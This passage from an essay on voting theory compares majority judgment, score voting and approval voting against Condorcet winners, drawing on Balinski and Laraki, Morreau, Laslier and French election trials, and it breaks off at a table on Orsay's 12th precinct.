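Balinski and Laraki answer this by replacing numbers with words and tying the words to a precise question. Their ballot for the 2012 French poll asked voters to judge "in conscience", considering everything relevant, what kind of president each candidate would be. In *Election by Majority Judgment*, on the 2007 trial in Orsay, they call such a scale absolute because a grade depends only on the voter's view of that one candidate.

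Advocates of grading argue that grades vary less in meaning from voter to voter than the marks on other ballots do, though they don't claim that all voters understand the words identically. One voter may think their first choice excellent while another thinks theirs mediocre, so two grades of Excellent have more in common than two first places. Approval ballots often contain no question for voters to answer. The Social Choice and Welfare Society, an association of voting theorists, told its members only that they could tick any number of boxes, so each had to decide what a tick meant.

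This is a good reason to prefer worded grades to bare ticks, but a weaker reason to prefer them to pairwise majorities. A pairwise count assumes only that a voter who ranks x above y prefers x to y, so two voters needn't mean the same thing by a first place. Comparing grades across voters requires the stronger assumption that a grade means the same from each of them, and that assumption needs better evidence.

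Balinski and Laraki direct a separate charge at score voting. They call sums and averages "meaningless" unless equal steps on the scale stand for equal differences. In diving, for instance, judges award marks in half points, and going from 9 to 9½ is much harder than going from 4½ to 5. Danish schools give 12 points for Outstanding, 10 for Excellent, 7 for Good, 4 for Fair, 2 for Adequate and 0 for Inadequate, in an attempt to make the steps reflect real differences. In the following invented example, the choice of points decides the winner:

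| Candidate | Grades from four voters | Danish points | Points in equal steps, from 5 to 0 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent, Excellent, Inadequate, Inadequate | 20 | 8 | Inadequate |
| B | Good, Fair, Fair, Fair | 19 | 9 | Fair |

A wins with the Danish points and B wins with equal steps, while majority judgment elects B without using points.

Supporters of score voting can reply that points are shares of influence, not measurements. A voter who knows that the points will be added up knows exactly what effect one more point has, and that effect is the same whoever gives it. This answers the objection that points are meaningless, but it weakens the claim that a larger gap on the ballot shows a stronger preference, since two voters with equally strong preferences may choose to use different amounts of influence.

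Even if everyone agrees on what the grades Excellent, Good, Fair and Poor mean, the words don't determine whether the step from Excellent to Good is larger than the step from Fair to Poor. When two voters each grade the same two candidates, we can tell whose grades are further apart only in special cases, such as when one voter's gap contains the other's, as Excellent to Poor contains Good to Fair.

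The three-voter election is one of these cases. Voter 3's gap, from 1 to 10, covers both voter 1's, from 5 to 6, and voter 2's, from 7 to 8. Since those two don't overlap, her gap is larger than both together, however we space the grades. Comparable levels are therefore enough to justify electing y, and the objection to point totals doesn't affect the example. But if voter 2 is just a more generous grader, the two smaller gaps coincide, and y's grades no longer dominate x's. A shared language of grades supports overriding the majority in some cases, but it doesn't establish in general that one voter's preference is stronger than another's.

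### Graders with different thresholds

Morreau's *Grading in Groups* examines what happens if people draw the lines between grades in different places. In his example, two teachers each mark one test by Jack and one by Jill. Mr Easy gives a B for anything 60% or above, while Ms Measly requires at least 85% for a B and may give a D for a score as high as 65%.

| Student | Mr Easy's test | Ms Measly's test |
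|---|---|---|
| Jack | 63%, so B | 88%, so B |
| Jill | 89%, so B | 64%, so D |

Someone who sees only the grades will choose Jack, who has two Bs to Jill's B and D. But Jill has the better scores, 89 and 64 against 88 and 63. Jack's grades therefore dominate Jill's, although her scores dominate his. Even domination, the least controversial reason for electing someone the majority rejects, can favour the wrong candidate when voters' thresholds differ.

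Morreau develops this into a theorem. He calls a way of combining grades "sound" if its ranking always agrees with the one that the graders' exact estimates of merit would produce. If nothing is known about where each grader draws the lines between grades, a grader who gives x a B and y a C might have the same estimates in mind as one who gives x an A and y an F. We can therefore learn only each grader's ranking from the grades, and Arrow's theorem becomes relevant again. Suppose there are at least three candidates, people may rank them in any way, and the ranking by exact estimates orders each pair independently of the other candidates. Then no sound method can always give a complete ranking, respect unanimity and have no dictator.

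At the other extreme, sound grading is possible if everyone is known to use the same thresholds. In Morreau's example, two graders may award only A, C or F, and the group uses B and D only for averages. If the five grades cover equal ranges of merit, an A and a C always average to a B, and an A and an F to a C. The ranking by these average grades then always agrees with the grades that the graders' averaged estimates deserve.

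Real elections lie between these extremes. People who share a language don't use Excellent to mean anything they like, so the theorem doesn't prove that grades in an election contain no more information than rankings. It does prove that using words isn't enough, because the additional information depends on how far voters' thresholds agree. Morreau points out that this problem is less fundamental than the one in Sen's theorem, because people can learn to use words alike even if their feelings can't be made comparable. Expert panels do this by practising on examples and discussing difficult cases.

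An electorate of millions can't train in this way, and Morreau doubts that campaign coverage would have the same effect. Survey researchers sometimes correct afterwards for differences in how respondents use words. For example, they may ask every respondent to also rate short descriptions of fictional cases, called anchoring vignettes. Election officials could hardly make such corrections, because lowering a voter's Excellent to Good would be tampering with the ballot. Laslier also remarks that the assumption of a shared meaning can seem "dubious and unverifiable", although his own objections to the median don't depend on rejecting it.

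Morreau also suggests that harsh and generous graders might cancel out in a large electorate. Comparing averages doesn't require this, because a voter who is equally harsh towards both candidates leaves the difference between their grades unchanged. Voters may also use different numbers of points to express the same strength of preference. These differences can cancel out too, if they are unrelated to which candidate a voter prefers. But averages become misleading if one candidate's supporters habitually use more of the scale than the other's.

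Grading errors that cancel out in an average can still change the median. Suppose 51% of voters would give A a 7 and B a 6 on a shared scale, and 49% would give A a 3 and B a 6. A then has the higher median, 7 to 6. Now let a third of each group grade both candidates two points too high and another third two points too low. The errors cancel in the averages, which stay at about 5 for A and 6 for B. But A's median falls to 5 while B's remains 6, so majority judgment elects B instead of A.

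In some tasks, different standards can even be useful. Morreau's *Supergrading* proposes a way of combining grades that separates more items when graders' standards differ. Two teachers who both pass essays worth at least 50 can't distinguish an essay worth 60 from one worth 80, but they can if one sets the pass mark at 70. *The wisdom of collective grading* discusses a possible drawback: groups whose members bring varied knowledge often understand grades differently as well, and the misunderstandings might offset the benefit. The advantage is also harder to obtain in an election, because voters often disagree about what makes a good president, whereas both teachers are trying to find the essays' order of merit.

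### How people actually use grades

French experiments have tested whether the numbers on the ballot influence voters. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues invited about 5,000 voters in three cities to grade the candidates during the first round of the 2012 presidential election, and 2,340 took part (*Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?*, 2013). The experiment used four scales: 0 and 1; −1, 0 and 1; 0, 1 and 2; and whole numbers from 0 to 20.

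The second and third of these scales differ only by a constant. If voters treated them as the same three steps, subtracting one from every grade on the scale from 0 to 2 would give the results on the scale from −1 to 1. In a separate analysis of how voters adapt to the scales, Baujard and colleagues found that the scales were not equivalent in this way, and that negative grades had a symbolic power that affected some candidates more than others. With a second experiment during the 2017 election, Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020) confirmed in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* that a negative grade puts polarising candidates at a disadvantage.

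These experiments compare scales, not voters, so they don't directly test whether two people mean the same thing by a 1. But they show that the size of a step depends partly on its label, which is a problem for methods that add up steps. The 2012 analysis also found no inconsistency in voters' orders of preference across the scales. Pairwise majorities depend only on those orders, which were the part of the ballot that the choice of scale affected least.

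Balinski and Laraki report the highest grade that each voter gave to anyone, in the 2007 trial, with twelve candidates, and in the 2012 poll, with ten:

| Highest grade on the ballot | 2007 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | not offered | 34% |
| Excellent | 52% | 35% |
| Very Good | 37% | 23% |
| Good | 9% | 6% |
| Fair | 2% | 1% |
| Poor or To Reject | 1% | 0% |

On about two-thirds of the 2012 ballots, no candidate received the top grade, so stretching would have raised the favourite's grade on all of them. If those voters meant what they wrote, stretching would discard a real opinion about the candidates. But a voter whose favourite gets only Good may either think poorly of all ten candidates or grade strictly, and we can't tell which from the ballots.

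Expert judgments leave the same ambiguity. At a 1976 wine tasting in Paris, eleven connoisseurs used the standard French scale from 0 to 20 and gave one wine grades ranging from 2 to 17. Balinski and Laraki cite the case to show that experts have subjective opinions too. The gap seems too large to come only from some judges being stricter than others, but we can't tell from the grades alone how much of it is due to strictness.

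Polls offer some evidence that an electorate as a whole uses worded grades steadily. The Pew Research Center put the question from its March 2016 poll, described earlier, to American voters four times that year:

| Share answering average, good or great | January | March | August | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 53% | 53% | 53% | 55% |
| Donald Trump | 43% | 38% | 42% | 42% |

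Clinton's figures hardly moved during a turbulent campaign, so people probably don't choose the words at random. They may still have different thresholds, because the figures would be just as steady if each person kept to a private standard all year.

Morreau cites more direct evidence from studies of words for probability, in which graduate students and members of a scientific advisory board differed widely over what expressions such as "likely" and "almost certain" mean. If educated people disagree that much about "likely", voters may well disagree about "good", which has no numerical definition. But these studies don't establish how often such disagreement would change the winner, and Morreau writes that he knows of no research on how often different thresholds lead to false conclusions about who is better.

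## What happens when voters exaggerate

Voters who agree on what the grades mean may still misreport their opinions. Under score voting, the three friends chose mushroom over pepperoni by 25 points to 18. Suppose one of the two who slightly prefer pepperoni raises it from 9 to 10 and lowers mushroom from 8 to 0. Pepperoni now wins by 19 to 17. The friend who can't eat pepperoni can't prevent this, because raising mushroom from 9 to 10 only narrows the result to 19 to 18. Score voting protected that friend only as long as both of the others reported that their preference was slight.

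### Why averages reward extreme grades

In a large electorate, the best ballot under score voting normally uses only the two ends of the scale. Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference Intensity Representation*, start from the fact that a ballot matters only if it breaks a near tie for first place. Write *u* for the value a voter puts on a candidate's election and *b* for the points she gives. For each pair of candidates i and j, let *p* be the chance that one more point of difference between them changes the winner from one to the other. The expected gain from a ballot is then the sum, over all pairs, of

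*p*(i, j) × (*b*(i) − *b*(j)) × (*u*(i) − *u*(j)).

A voter who values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0 should give A a 10 and C a 0. Each point she gives B may help B beat C, a gain of 6 for her, or help B beat A, a loss of 4. If a near tie between A and B is as likely as one between B and C, each point is worth 6 − 4 = 2 times the chance of either, so she should give B all ten. If a near tie between A and B is three times as likely as one between B and C, each point is worth 6 − 12 = −6 times the chance of a near tie between B and C, so she should give B none. In each case every point is worth the same, so she has no reason to stop at her honest 6.

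Her honest ballot of 10, 6, 0 is a blend of two others, 60% of 10, 10, 0 and 40% of 10, 0, 0. Its expected gain is the same blend of their expected gains, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Núñez and Laslier call a ballot extremal if it isn't a blend of other ballots and doesn't treat all candidates alike. They prove that if two methods that add up points have the same extremal ballots, apart from the size of the points, the same candidates can win under both in large elections. The extremal ballots of score voting give every candidate either the top or the bottom grade, as approval ballots do. So with strategic voters, score voting turns into approval voting, however many grades the scale has.

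This need not happen in a small electorate, where a voter may know roughly how many points a candidate needs. Suppose the same voter thinks the other voters' points total either 5 for A, 20 for B and 25 for C, or 20 for A, 23 for B and 10 for C. She gives A a 10 and C a 0. In the first case, B needs at least 6 points from her to beat C. In the second, A beats B only if she gives B at most 6. Her honest 6 elects B in the first case and A in the second, and no other grade does both. But *Overstating*, an earlier version of Núñez and Laslier's work, reports that even in small electorates a longer scale does little to change which candidates can win.

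### Why a median moves less

Exaggerating a grade changes the median only if the grade crosses the median. Suppose five voters give a candidate 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9. If the fourth voter raises her 8 to a 10, the average rises from 6 to 6.4, but the median stays at 6. She could move the median only by lowering her grade below 6, which would take the median further from her own opinion. So voters who want the group's grade for one candidate to be as close as possible to their own can't do better than grade honestly.

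Laslier accepts this argument but points out that it doesn't apply to a choice among several candidates, where voters want one candidate to finish ahead of another, whatever the grades. In the three-voter election, x had grades of 6, 8 and 1, y had 5, 7 and 10, and y won under both methods. Voter 2, who prefers x, can make x win under majority judgment just by lowering y's grade from 7 to 5, which reduces y's median to 5, below x's median of 6. To make x win under score voting, she would have to give grades at or near the ends of the scale, such as 10 for x and 1 for y.

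In a large electorate, a single vote is most likely to matter under majority judgment when two candidates have the same median grade. A voter who honestly grades both above that median can help her favourite only by grading the other below it. Voters therefore have the same incentive as under score voting to raise one candidate and lower the other, but they only need to move the grades across the median.

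In the 2012 French poll, the median method was easier to manipulate than score voting, and a small share of voters could have changed its winner. Hollande and Bayrou tied on a median of Good, and Hollande ranked ahead with 45.05% of his grades above Good and 43.28% below. Suppose 1.8% of the voters had preferred Bayrou and lowered Hollande from Good to Fair. Hollande's share below Good would have risen to 45.08%, more than his share above it, and Bayrou would have won. Under score voting, with 6 points for Outstanding down to 0 for the lowest grade, Hollande led by about 300 points to 279 per 100 voters. A voter who honestly grades Bayrou higher can shift that difference by at most five points, so more than 4.2% of voters would have had to exaggerate to make Bayrou win.

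### Skating judges and simulated electorates

Balinski and Laraki base their claim that majority judgment resists manipulation partly on a figure-skating competition with nine judges. Under a method that adds points, each judge could have produced exactly the order of finish they preferred by changing only their own marks. A companion analysis of the same competition found that majority judgment drastically reduced these opportunities. Diving officials have moved some way towards the median for a similar reason. With seven judges, they drop the two highest and two lowest marks for each dive and add the other three. Dropping one more at each end would leave only the median.

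Simulation results are less favourable. Laslier cites studies, including a 2015 thesis by François Durand, that found both score voting and majority judgment highly manipulable. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) estimated how often honest voting is secure under eight methods, meaning that no group of voters could all gain by changing their ballots together. Instant runoff was the least vulnerable to strategic voting, while the Borda count, Coombs, approval voting and score voting were the most vulnerable.

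These results are consistent with the skating analysis, because a judge who acts alone has less power over a median than a large group does. One judge in nine can move the median only as far as the next grade. A candidate's supporters can all exaggerate at once, and fewer than one voter in fifty could have decided the contest between Hollande and Bayrou. In public elections, the power of groups matters more than the power of a lone voter. However, Laslier warns that nobody has yet shown how relevant the simulated probabilities are to real voting. Balinski and Laraki can also reply that voters are most tempted to exaggerate about polarised pairs, where majority judgment agrees with majority rule.

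Bucklin voting resembles majority judgment but uses ranks instead of grades. Several American states and cities adopted versions of it between 1910 and 1930. Officials counted first choices, then added lower choices until some candidate had the support of half the voters. Many voters named only one candidate, which kept their ballots from helping a second choice defeat the first. Laslier thinks they may have done this out of strategy or habit. Some places responded by requiring voters to rank two or three candidates. As far as Laslier knows, every place that used the method eventually gave it up.

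Many participants in the 2012 French poll gave no candidate the top grade, but the poll didn't elect anyone, so they had little reason to exaggerate.

### How the Condorcet winner comes back

Strategic voting can restore a Condorcet winner whom honest grades would have rejected. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, assumes that voters know from polls who is likely to finish first and second. He shows that each voter's best approval ballot then follows two rules:

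- Approve every candidate you prefer to the expected leader, and none you like less than the leader.
- Approve the leader only if you prefer him or her to the expected runner-up.

In his model, each approval has a small chance of going unrecorded, so the result is never certain. An approval for a trailing candidate matters only if that candidate is in a near tie for first place. In a large electorate, such a tie is far more likely to involve the expected leader than anyone else, so the voter needs to compare the candidate only with the leader. The leader's most likely near tie is with the runner-up, which explains the second rule. How strongly the voter prefers one candidate to another makes no difference.

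Condorcet's 81 voters can serve as an example if each stands for thousands. The grades in the table are invented but fit the rankings. In them, the voters who prefer A to B do so only slightly, while the others strongly prefer B.

| Voters | Ranking | Honest grades for A, B, C | Approve if B leads and A is second | Approve if A leads and B is second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C | 10, 9, 0 | A | A |
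| 1 | A, C, B | 10, 8, 9 | A, C | A |
| 29 | B, A, C | 1, 10, 0 | B | B |
| 10 | B, C, A | 0, 10, 1 | B | B, C |
| 10 | C, A, B | 9, 8, 10 | A, C | A, C |
| 1 | C, B, A | 0, 9, 10 | B, C | B, C |
| Total for A, B, C | | 429, 757, 129 | 41, 40, 12 | 41, 40, 21 |

A is the Condorcet winner, but honest grades elect B by a wide margin. If a poll reports those grades, voters will expect B to lead and A to come second. If they then cast their best approval ballots, A wins by 41 to 40. If the next poll puts A ahead of B, voters adjust their ballots again, and A still wins by 41 to 40. Voters' expectations are now correct and nobody has a reason to change their ballot, so this is an equilibrium. Under score voting, the same voters would give a 10 to each candidate they approve and a 0 to the others, and A would win by 410 points to 400.

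The general proof starts from the fact that every voter approves exactly one of the two front-runners, the one he or she prefers. The leader's approvals therefore equal the votes the leader would get against the runner-up one to one. Every other candidate's approvals equal the votes that candidate would get against the leader. If the leader wins as expected and there are no ties, the runner-up has approvals from fewer than half the voters, and the rest have fewer still. The leader therefore beats each rival one to one and is the Condorcet winner. Conversely, if voters expect the Condorcet winner to lead, that candidate wins with approvals from more than half the voters, while every rival gets approvals from fewer than half.

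Laslier concludes that if there is a Condorcet winner with a single strongest rival, the only equilibrium elects the Condorcet winner. If there is no Condorcet winner, any expected leader loses to another candidate whom more than half the voters prefer, so there is no equilibrium without ties.

Laboratory experiments give this picture of the voter some support. In *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*, Blais, Laslier and colleagues (2009) found that rational-choice theory predicted individual votes very well under approval voting but poorly in two-round elections. They conclude that people vote strategically when the calculations are not too difficult.

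The weaker part of the model is its ordering of the near ties. Another standard model makes the number of voters uncertain. Suppose that in this model A and B are each expected to get 40% of the votes and C 20%. If A and C tied, each would most likely have a vote total equal to about 28% of the expected turnout, well behind B. For A and C to tie for first place, B would have to fall too, so all three would be close together. A voter deciding whether to approve C must then compare C with both A and B. Durand, Macé and Núñez (2019), in *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson Games*, prove that the ordering behind Laslier's two rules never holds in a stable equilibrium of this model.

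The Condorcet winner still does well when voters exaggerate. Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023) show in *Voter coordination in elections* that, with three candidates and at least some voters holding each possible ranking, approval voting always has an equilibrium that elects the Condorcet winner, if there is one. Other equilibria may not elect that candidate, but the paper's simulations suggest that such failures are rare. Strength of preference also still matters a little, because in the equilibrium they construct, voters who rank the third candidate between the two front-runners approve that candidate only if they value him or her highly enough.

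### Equilibria that leave the Condorcet winner out

De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier (2005), in *Approval Voting*, found small electorates in which strategic voting fails the Condorcet winner. One has three voters, who value four candidates as follows:

| Voter | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

Candidate d beats each of the others by two to one. But if the voters repeatedly rule out any ballot that another ballot always matches or beats, each voter ends up approving only their favourite. Candidates a, b and c then tie with one approval each, d gets none, and a random draw picks the winner. No voter gains by also approving d. For voter 1, the three-way draw is worth (10 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 3.7, and adding d to the tie would reduce that to 3.5.

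In another equilibrium, all three voters also approve d, who then wins. It holds only because no single voter can change the result. De Sinopoli and colleagues report that it is no longer an equilibrium once voters allow for small mistakes by the others.

Someone who cares about intensity has little to regret in this example. All three voters prefer the draw to d, who also has the lowest total value, 9 against 11, 10 and 12. Another of their examples is harder to excuse:

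| Voter | a | b | c | d | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 867 | 866 | 0 | a and c |
| 2 | 115 | 1000 | 0 | 35 | b, and a three times in four |
| 3 | 0 | 35 | 115 | 1000 | d, and c three times in four |

Here b is the Condorcet winner and c the Condorcet loser. Voters 2 and 3 choose at random whether to approve a second candidate, and no voter can gain by voting differently. Voter 1 skips her second choice, b, and approves her third. Candidate b wins only if all four candidates tie and b wins the random draw, which has a probability of 1/64. Candidate c wins with a probability of 31/64. If the voters' numbers are comparable, b also has by far the highest total, 1,902, and c the lowest, 981. This equilibrium does badly by both Condorcet's standard and the standard of intensity. Under plurality, the only equilibrium that passes the paper's test of stability is certain to elect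 b.

Laslier's theorem does not apply to these examples, because it covers only equilibria without ties and here the candidates most likely to win are tied. Adding voters does not always remove the problem. De Sinopoli and colleagues extend the second example to any odd number of voters by adding pairs of voters whose ballots cancel out, one approving a and b and the other c and d. But such exact balance is unlikely in a public election, so the examples show that a Condorcet winner does not always win, but give less reason to doubt that one usually will.

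### The criterion met, the intensities lost

Supporters of approval voting and score voting can use Laslier's theorem to answer their critics, whose usual counterexamples assume honest ballots. If voters follow the polls and vote to influence the result, these methods may elect Condorcet winners in practice even though they fail the criterion. This answer doesn't automatically cover majority judgment, because Núñez and Laslier's equivalence applies only to methods that add points.

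But anyone who gives this answer has to give up the argument from intensity. In the example with 81 voters, suppose instead that those who prefer A felt strongly and the others hardly cared. The rankings, the strategic ballots and the result of 41 to 40 would all be the same, so nobody could tell from the ballots which electorate had voted. A supporter of score voting therefore can't claim both that voters exaggerate enough to elect the Condorcet winner and that the gaps between the same voters' grades would justify electing someone else.

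If only some voters exaggerate, neither defence is secure. Suppose 79 of the 81 voters give a 10 to each candidate they approve of and a 0 to the rest. The other two, who are among the 30 with the ranking A, B, C, honestly give A a 10 and B a 9. B then wins by 418 points to 410, although A is the Condorcet winner and would have won if those two had also exaggerated. The reported gaps don't justify the result either, because B's supporters would have given the same grades if they had barely preferred B.

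## How often the methods disagree

Most examples of a graded method rejecting a Condorcet winner are invented, so they show that it can happen but not how often. A Condorcet winner usually exists. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found one in 86% of a large collection of real rankings, which includes Formula 1 races as well as elections. There is much less evidence about graded ballots, and it comes from simulated electorates and a handful of real votes and polls.

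### Grades drawn at random

Brams and Potthoff let a computer draw the grades. Every grade on the scale was equally likely, whoever the voter and the candidate. They ran 10,000 elections for each combination of voters, candidates and grades, and counted a paradox of grading systems whenever the candidates with the highest average were not exactly the pairwise winners. With three grades, it occurred this often:

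| Candidates | 3 voters | 9 voters | 50 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 27% | 23% |
| 5 | 33% | 38% | 33% |
| 10 | 45% | 49% | 43% |

The methods disagree more often when the scale has more grades. With three candidates and 25 voters, the estimated rate of disagreement rises from 25% with three grades to 34% with nine. The highest estimate is 56%, for five candidates, six voters and nine grades.

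These percentages are much higher than the rate at which score voting rejects a Condorcet winner, because Brams and Potthoff count other cases as paradoxes too. They include elections where the Condorcet winner ties for the highest average, and elections where three candidates form a cycle and one of them has the highest average.

In the column for three voters, every case is of this kind. Suppose C is the Condorcet winner and the grades are 0, 1 and 2. If C beats A by two votes to one, C's two supporters together put C ahead by at least two points, and A's one supporter can put A ahead by at most two. If nobody prefers A, C is ahead. C's total is therefore never below A's. The same reasoning shows that no candidate can have a higher total than the Condorcet winner when there are four voters, yet the simulation gives rates of up to 47% there.

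Brams and Potthoff think their figures greatly overestimate how often the methods would disagree in actual elections. Random grades make all the candidates equally popular on average, and few elections are that close. They mention the 1977 Democratic primary for mayor of New York as an exception, in which five candidates each got more than 10% of the vote and Edward Koch came first with 19.8%.

They also simulated what they call strategic voters, who give at least one candidate the top grade and at least one the bottom grade but otherwise grade at random. This hardly changes the results. With three candidates, nine voters and three grades, the rate is 24% instead of 27%. If these voters used only the top and bottom grades, like the strategic voters in Núñez and Laslier's analysis, the paradox could not occur.

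### Where the disagreement comes from

With two candidates and a large electorate, we can calculate the rate directly. Suppose the two are equally popular, and voters grade independently of each other. The difference between the totals and the size of the majority then behave like two normally distributed quantities with a correlation *r*, where

*r* = (average gap) / (square root of the average squared gap),

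counting only voters who grade the two candidates differently. The totals and the majority favour different candidates with probability arccos(*r*)/π.

With random grades of 0, 1 and 2, two-thirds of these gaps are one point and a third are two points. The average gap is 4/3 and the average squared gap is 2, so *r* is about 0.94 and the probability is 10.8%. For a scale with *g* equally likely grades, *r*² works out at 2(*g* + 1)/(3*g*):

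| Grades on the scale | Average and majority disagree | Share of the possible gain that the majority's choice secures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 10.8% | 94% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 89% |
| 7 | 16.2% | 87% |
| 11 | 17.5% | 85% |
| 101 | 19.4% | 82% |

The last column shows how much better the majority's choice is than a coin toss between the two candidates, with grades taken as measures of how good a result is for the voter. 100% means doing as well as always electing the candidate with the higher total, and the percentage equals *r*. Voters lose less from following the majority than the rate of disagreement might suggest, because the two counts tend to disagree when the totals are close.

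As with stretched grades, the two counts always agree if every voter who has a preference reports the same gap. They also nearly always agree when one candidate is clearly more popular. Suppose 1,000 voters have a preference, each has a 55% chance of preferring x, and the gaps on both sides are one or two points in the proportions above. The average and the majority then favour different candidates in fewer than one election in 400.

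Score voting with the grades 2, 1 and 0 has been studied in its own right since Smaoui and Lepelley (2013) tested it against the usual criteria in *Le système de vote par note à trois niveaux*. Lepelley, El Ouafdi and Smaoui (2020) compared it with plurality, the Borda count and approval voting in *On the Condorcet efficiency of evaluative voting (and other voting rules)*. Condorcet efficiency is the probability that a method elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. They assume three candidates and voters whose preferences have at most three levels, so three grades are enough to express them. This leaves out another possible source of disagreement, voters who prefer one candidate to another but have too few grades to show it.

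Such assumptions also matter for approval voting. Approval voting has the same Condorcet efficiency as plurality in the standard model with three candidates, a very large electorate and all strict rankings equally likely. According to *The Condorcet Efficiency Advantage that Voter Indifference Gives to Approval Voting*, it does better than plurality once some voters are indifferent between candidates.

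### Grades that look more like real ones

Rolland and colleagues compared six ways of generating grades with two sets of real ones. The first comes from a survey on the 2009 European election, in which 972 Danish voters graded eight candidates from 0 to 10. The second comes from an experiment with 26,633 participants during the 2017 French presidential election and covers the five leading candidates. Real voters often use the ends of the scale, and some candidates get many of the highest grades and many of the lowest. Uniform random grades have neither feature. Rolland and colleagues conclude that estimates of how often paradoxes occur are probably unrealistic if they rely on such grades.

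One remedy is to draw each candidate's grades from a separate curve, so that some candidates are popular and others are not. Beta distributions, a flexible family of curves, imitate the real grade distributions fairly well. But this method still draws each voter's grades for different candidates independently. That is a serious fault in a study of Condorcet winners because the majority depends on which grades occur together on the same ballot, as with the constructed ballots for Hollande and Sarkozy.

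Rolland and colleagues recommend a spatial model instead. It places voters and candidates at random in a space whose two or three dimensions stand for political issues, and voters give lower grades to candidates who are farther away. Darlington also favours spatial models, citing Tideman and Plassmann's study of hundreds of real elections. Rolland and colleagues add that nobody knows whether the Danish and French grades are typical.

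Score voting always elects the Condorcet winner in a spatial model where voters stand at even intervals along a line and their grades fall steadily with distance. Voters to the left of both candidates all prefer the left-hand one by the distance between the two, and voters to the right of both prefer the right-hand one by the same amount. The preferences of voters in between cancel out around the midpoint. The candidate with more voters on his or her outer side therefore has both the majority and the higher total. By contrast, when grades are uniform random on a long scale, the majority and the total disagree about almost one pair of candidates in five.

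In spatial models, the agreement can fail if voters form clusters, if grades fall unevenly with distance, or if a second issue matters. Merrill (1985), in *A statistical model for Condorcet efficiency based on simulation*, found that many methods would have a low Condorcet efficiency in a polarised society. Approval voting and the Coombs method were the least sensitive to changes in his assumptions.

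### How much utility is at stake

Condorcet efficiency measures a method's success only for someone who already thinks the Condorcet winner should win. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, therefore rated seven methods in random and spatial electorates, both by how often they elected the Condorcet winner and by how much utility their winners gave the average voter. If honest grades equal utilities, score voting by definition elects the candidate with the highest average utility, so the remaining question is how far the Condorcet winner falls short of that.

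Survey data suggest that approval voting and Condorcet methods may not disagree in ways that matter much. American election surveys ask people to rate politicians in degrees on a "feeling thermometer". In *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures*, Merrill and Tideman (1991) treated the ratings from the presidential elections of 1972 to 1984 as utilities and worked out who would win under different methods. The winners under approval voting and under a Condorcet method had remarkably similar average utilities, while plurality winners had significantly lower ones. Either the two methods mostly elected the same people, or they elected different people with similar average utilities. The comparison assumes that a degree is worth the same to every voter, and score voting makes the same assumption about its points.

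### Real graded ballots

This table lists real votes and polls in which people graded the candidates. The averages use equal steps between grades. The approvals come from the same grades, and where the choice of cutoff affects the winner, brackets show the lowest grade that counts as approval. A dash means that the result can't be worked out from the summary figures.

| Vote or poll | Ballots | Condorcet winner | Highest average | Majority judgment | Most approvals |
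|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship jury, 2015 | 6 | A | A | A | A and B tie (Good), A (Very Good) |
| Doctoral Council, 2015 | 16 | Economist | Economist | Economist | Economist |
| Orsay, three precincts, 2007 | 1,733 | Bayrou | Bayrou | Bayrou | Bayrou |
| Orsay, 12th precinct only, 2007 | 573 | Bayrou | – | Royal | Bayrou (Good), Royal (Very Good) |
| French poll, 2012 | 737 | – | Hollande | Hollande | Bayrou (Good), Hollande (Very Good) |
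| American poll, March 2016 | 1,787 | – | Kasich | Kasich | Kasich (Average), Sanders (Good) |

The first two votes took place at the Université Paris-Dauphine, and real fellowships depended on them. These are the six judges' grades for the six students, with 4 for Excellent, 3 for Very Good, 2 for Good, 1 for Passable and 0 for Insufficient:

| Student | Judges 1 to 6 | Total | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
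| A | 4, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 23 | 4 |
| B | 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 3 | 18 | 3 |
| C | 1, 4, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 17 | 3 |
| D | 3, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 2 |
| E | 2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 2 |
| F | 3, 1, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 8 | 1 |

No judge graded anyone above A, so A is the Condorcet winner. F loses to everyone and comes last under every method. The methods disagree only about the two pairs discussed earlier. The majority prefers C to B and D to E, but score voting and majority judgment both put B ahead of C and rank D and E as tied.

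If A had turned the fellowship down, C would have been the Condorcet winner, because C beats B, D, E and F, but score voting and majority judgment would both have chosen B. The choice of points is unlikely to change the score voting result, because B stays ahead unless the single step from Very Good to Excellent is worth more than the two steps from Passable to Very Good.

The second vote was for one extra fellowship. Sixteen members of the university's Doctoral Council graded an economist, a mathematician and a computer scientist A, B or C. The economist beat both rivals head to head and also had the best grades. The other two tied seven to seven, with two members indifferent, but the mathematician's grades dominated the computer scientist's. Balinski and Laraki point out that only five of the sixteen members used only the top and bottom grades, though much was at stake.

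### Bayrou, Royal and Sarkozy in 2007

The trial in Orsay, a suburb of Paris, is the most informative, because *Election by Majority Judgment* gives results for every pair of candidates. On the day of the first round in 2007, 74% of the people who voted officially in three precincts also graded the twelve candidates on a scale from Excellent to To Reject. François Bayrou, the centrist, beat Ségolène Royal by 56% to 44% and Nicolas Sarkozy by 60% to 40%, counting a voter who graded two candidates equally as half a vote for each. He also had the highest average and won under majority judgment. In the official count, he finished third both in these precincts and nationally. He led both Sarkozy and Royal in national head-to-head polls, so the two-round system probably eliminated a Condorcet winner.

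Jean-Marie Le Pen was the Condorcet loser. He lost every head-to-head contest, even against a candidate who received one in 600 official votes. No graded method came close to electing him, because 74% of the participants graded him To Reject.

In the 12th precinct, majority judgment did reject the Condorcet winner. Bayrou beat Royal there by 53.5% to 46.5% and Sarkozy by 59% to 41%, but Royal won:

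| | Above Good | Good | Below Good |
|---|---|---|---|
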